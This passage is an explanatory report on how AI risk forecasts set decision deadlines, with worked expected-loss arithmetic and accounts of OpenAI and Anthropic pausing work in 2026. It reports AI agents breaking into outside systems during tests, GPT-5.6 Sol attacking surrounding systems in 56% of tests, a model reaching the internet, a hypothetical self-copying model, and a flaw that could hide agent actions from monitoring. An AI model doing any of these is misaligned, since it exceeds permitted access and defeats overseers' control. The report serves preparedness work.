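Events with a chance of around 1% fall between these two, and for them the figure of a trillion questions is misleading. It is so large because nearly all the questions in the thought experiment concern ordinary events, on which the two forecasters agree. Suppose researchers asked only about events that one forecaster puts at 1% and the other at one in a million. If they asked about 300 independent questions and none of the events happened, the results would favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. Collecting 300 such questions would be hard, but a group that asked about many countries, industries and kinds of harm might manage it in a few years.

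Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, suggests another approach, which is to observe smaller losses from AI because they may help people learn about larger ones. Astronomers do this with asteroids, but they know how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. Suppose AI agents cause ten incidents a year that cost at least $1 million. The chance of a $1 billion incident within a year is about 31% if incidents become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, and 1% if they become ten times rarer. Telling these patterns apart would take a few dozen incidents with reliable cost figures, but the developers who have disclosed break-ins so far have mostly not said what the break-ins cost.

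## How does a forecast set a deadline for a decision?

Even a rough forecast can settle a decision if the people using it know which probability would change their minds. A protective measure is worth taking when

probability of the event × loss × share of the loss that the measure prevents > cost of the measure.

Suppose a company runs AI agents that might break into another organisation's systems. A break-in would cost $50 million, and a system that isolates the agents costs $3 million a year and would prevent 60% of the loss. The system's cost equals the expected loss it prevents when the probability of a break-in that year is 3 / (50 × 0.6), or 10%. If the forecast for the year is above 10%, the company should buy the system, and the decision is the same whether the true figure is 15% or 30%.

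The break-even probability depends on whose losses are counted. In the 2026 break-ins, much of the harm fell on organisations other than the developer. If the company in the example would bear only $10 million of the $50 million loss, its own break-even probability rises to 50%, and it may refuse a measure that is worth its cost when everyone's losses are counted. The formula also uses the average loss, so a firm that would go bankrupt after losing $50 million should act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

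### From a probability to a date

The formula shows whether to act but not when. To set a deadline, the company also needs to know the lead time, which is how long the measure takes to work once it is approved, and to decide how much total risk it will tolerate before the measure works. That decision is a value judgement, so a forecast can't settle it.

If the monthly risk is *r* and the tolerated total is *T*, the risk reaches the limit after

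ln(1 − *T*) / ln(1 − *r*)

months. At 2% a month and a limit of 10%, that is about 5.2 months. If the isolation system takes four months to install, the company has to decide within about 1.2 months. This is its decision deadline. The table shows what happens if the forecast is off by a factor of two in either direction.

| Monthly risk | Average loss prevented in a year | Risk reaches 10% after | Decision deadline |
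|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.4 million | 10.5 months | In 6.5 months |
| 2% | $6.5 million | 5.2 months | In 1.2 months |
| 4% | $11.6 million | 2.6 months | 1.4 months ago |

The system is worth its $3 million in every row, but the deadline varies by almost eight months between rows. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to choose a measure but not to schedule it. At 4% a month, the company should still install the system, but the risk will reach 15% before the system is working unless the company also takes a faster measure, such as cutting the agents off from the internet.

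Uncertainty about the rate brings the deadline forward. If the company thinks that 1%, 2% and 4% are equally likely, the possibility of 4% adds more risk than the possibility of 1% takes away. The average risk reaches 10% after 4.5 months, so the company has about two weeks to decide.

A rising risk can be even more misleading. If the monthly risk starts at 1% and grows by half a percentage point each month, the cumulative risk reaches 10% after 5.1 months. Someone who assumed the monthly risk would stay at 1% would expect to have 6.5 months to decide, but the real deadline is 1.1 months away.

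These deadlines assume that the safeguard removes all the risk. If it only halves a 2% monthly risk, the remaining 1% a month still adds up to the limit in 10.5 months, even with the safeguard in place today.

### Commitments without a date

An if-then commitment ties a decision to an observation instead of a date. For example, a company might promise to stop all isolated tests if any agent reaches the internet from one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a commitment fixes who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains two such commitments. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

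A company still needs a forecast to choose which sign to act on, because the sign has to appear early enough for the company to finish its response before the harm occurs. Suppose the risk is negligible until a model crosses some threshold and 4% a month afterwards. A company that starts building a four-month safeguard at the threshold accepts a 15% chance that the event happens before the safeguard is ready. To lower that chance, it could start at a lower threshold or promise a faster response. Stopping a test may take only minutes, so a company that promises to pause can wait for a later sign than one that promises to build a safeguard.

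People also have to agree that the observation has occurred. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Song and colleagues suggest that even competitors could gain from sharing carefully defined thresholds. Competition can also weaken the promised action. Mengesha and colleagues say Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

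Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers mainly for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. They advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed professional examinations and other striking milestones without any dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is a good argument against automatic changes in national policy, but a much weaker one against automatically stopping a single test, because staff can restart it an hour later.

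The recommended timing depends on the kind of policy. Security measures should start when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, before its release, and should be planned for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, although governments need years to build the programmes to deliver it.

They also observe that decision-makers learn little from a 20% forecast about whether their own actions would change that probability. The formula for acting represents this effect as the share of the loss that the measure prevents. A forecaster can supply it by giving two probabilities, one without the measure and one with it. For example, if the company's chance of a break-in is 2% a month without the isolation system, its chance within a year is 22%. If the system prevents 60% of break-ins, the chance within a year falls to about 9%.

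### Preparing before anyone agrees on a probability

Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, someone would have to detect the copy, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to have the computers shut down. A government can check whether it has these capabilities without knowing how likely the crisis is.

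Mengesha and colleagues favour this approach because preparations for one predicted event often fail in another. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the outcome.
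2. List the capabilities a government might need. They list 65.
3. For each capability in each scenario, judge whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. Rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.
4. Choose a decision rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and do little harm.

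They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and they assigned the ratings themselves, so the results mainly illustrate the method. Governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But one rule counts only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail.

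The method still depends partly on probabilities, because counting scenarios gives each one equal weight. The choice of scenarios therefore affects the ranking much as a forecast would. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their method doesn't show when to invest.

Preparation shortens the lead time, which moves the deadline later. If the company in the earlier example had designed and tested its isolation system in advance, it might need one month to install it instead of four. At a risk of 2% a month, its deadline would move from 1.2 months away to 4.2 months away. At 4%, it would move from 1.4 months ago to 1.6 months away. Some preparations take little effort, such as deciding now which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis.

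### Early on weak evidence, or late on strong evidence?

Waiting usually brings better evidence but leaves less time to act. In the earlier example, a warning sign appeared before 12 of 20 loss-of-control events and in 196 quiet months. Suppose a stronger sign appears before the same 12 events and in only 20 quiet months, but comes too late for a pause to prevent half of those events.

| Policy | Pauses | False alarms | Events prevented | Events that still happen |
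|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Pause at the strong sign | 32 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Pause at the weak sign | 208 | 196 | 12 | 8 |

If an event would be less than about five times as bad as a pause, the company should never pause. If it would be between five and 29 times as bad, the company should wait for the strong sign before pausing. If it would be more than 29 times as bad, the company should pause at the weak sign, although nearly all of its pauses will be false alarms.

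The harm from a missed warning and the losses from too much caution are both hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can usually see the harm from a missed warning and trace its cause, whereas the losses from too much caution are spread out and easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They add that the fear of catastrophe, taken to extremes, could justify almost any precaution. The table shows how to set a limit only if the reader is willing to put figures on both the harm and the losses. It also leaves out the possibility that staff who see frequent false alarms will ignore the next one.

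A company can partly avoid the dilemma by taking small, reversible steps on weak evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for its research systems. Monitoring software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. Otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

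OpenAI's own account leaves the decision to pause to staff, although Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic. Anthropic's tool acts automatically. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* quotes the company as saying that the tool blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent under OpenAI's rule might have up to an hour to do damage. Anthropic's tool leaves almost no time for damage, but each false alarm ends a harmless task before it is finished.

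### The pauses of July to September 2026

Developers paused work several times that summer. The table lists five decisions, some of which overlapped.

| What the company paused | Trigger | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face intrusion | New controls, one type of work at a time |
| Anthropic, after its July incidents: outside hacking tests of unreleased models, for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests | New safeguards |
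| OpenAI, 7 August: work on its Astra model that lacked stricter controls | Tests and expert assessments of Astra's hacking ability | New controls, one type of work at a time |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August: two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The intrusion and the Astra assessment | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September: training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Repairs and tests |

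Incidents triggered three of these pauses and helped trigger a fourth. None of the companies cited a probability that a harmful event would happen.

OpenAI's pause on 7 August came closest to acting on a forecast. The company had concluded the night before that it could not "rule out" Critical capability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns.

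On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Because OpenAI had acted before it was certain, it gained 25 days. But the assessment covered only what Astra could already do, and "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% or a 60% chance.

A trigger based only on ability can also miss differences in behaviour. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. Astra would still be more dangerous if it misbehaved elsewhere.

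A forecast had earlier given OpenAI time to prepare without waiting for an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that in December 2025 the company noted that its models' score on a hacking test had risen from 27% to 76% within a few months. It expected the rise to continue, so it planned for each new model as if it would reach the High level. Two months later it released the first model that it treated as High.

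OpenAI and Anthropic took different public positions after similar events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. That promise is worded like an if-then commitment but doesn't specify any observation that an outsider could check.

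Outsiders also had trouble checking whether OpenAI had ended its pause at the right time. Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet, and that the company then made repairs. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

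Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The decision to extend therefore has both a date and a condition, but only Anthropic can judge whether the condition is met.

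### A probability, a confidence level and a deadline

No published AI forecast appears to give all three together. The statements below each supply some of them.

| Statement | Likelihood | Confidence | Decision deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI Risk Outlook: AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 | 0.47% | None stated, though the models' answers differ | None |
| NCSC: fully automated advanced cyberattacks by 2027 | "Unlikely" | None | None |
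| Sentinel: Meta has the best AI system at the end of 2025 | 8% | A range of 5% to 18% | None |
| OpenAI: Astra has Critical hacking ability | "Cannot rule out" | Calls its evaluations preliminary | None, but it acted at once |
| Anthropic: its newest model needs more safeguards | None | None | Review in January |

Without a probability, readers can't compare the expected loss with the cost of a safeguard or work out when the risk will pass the limit. If the confidence level is missing, they can't tell whether another month of evidence is likely to change the forecast, as it would for the hospital in the earlier example but not for the shop. Without a deadline, they may wait for evidence that arrives too late to use. Forecasters usually can't set the deadline alone, because only the organisation that must act knows its lead time and how much risk it will tolerate.

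The company in the example could put all three in a short note dated 5 January: "There is a 13% chance that one of our agents will break into another organisation's systems in the next six months. Our confidence is low because monthly risks of 1%, 2% and 4% fit the evidence equally well, but a test in March should narrow the range. We tolerate a total risk of 10% and need four months to install the isolation system, so we must decide by 20 January." Managers reading this would know they can't wait for the March test.
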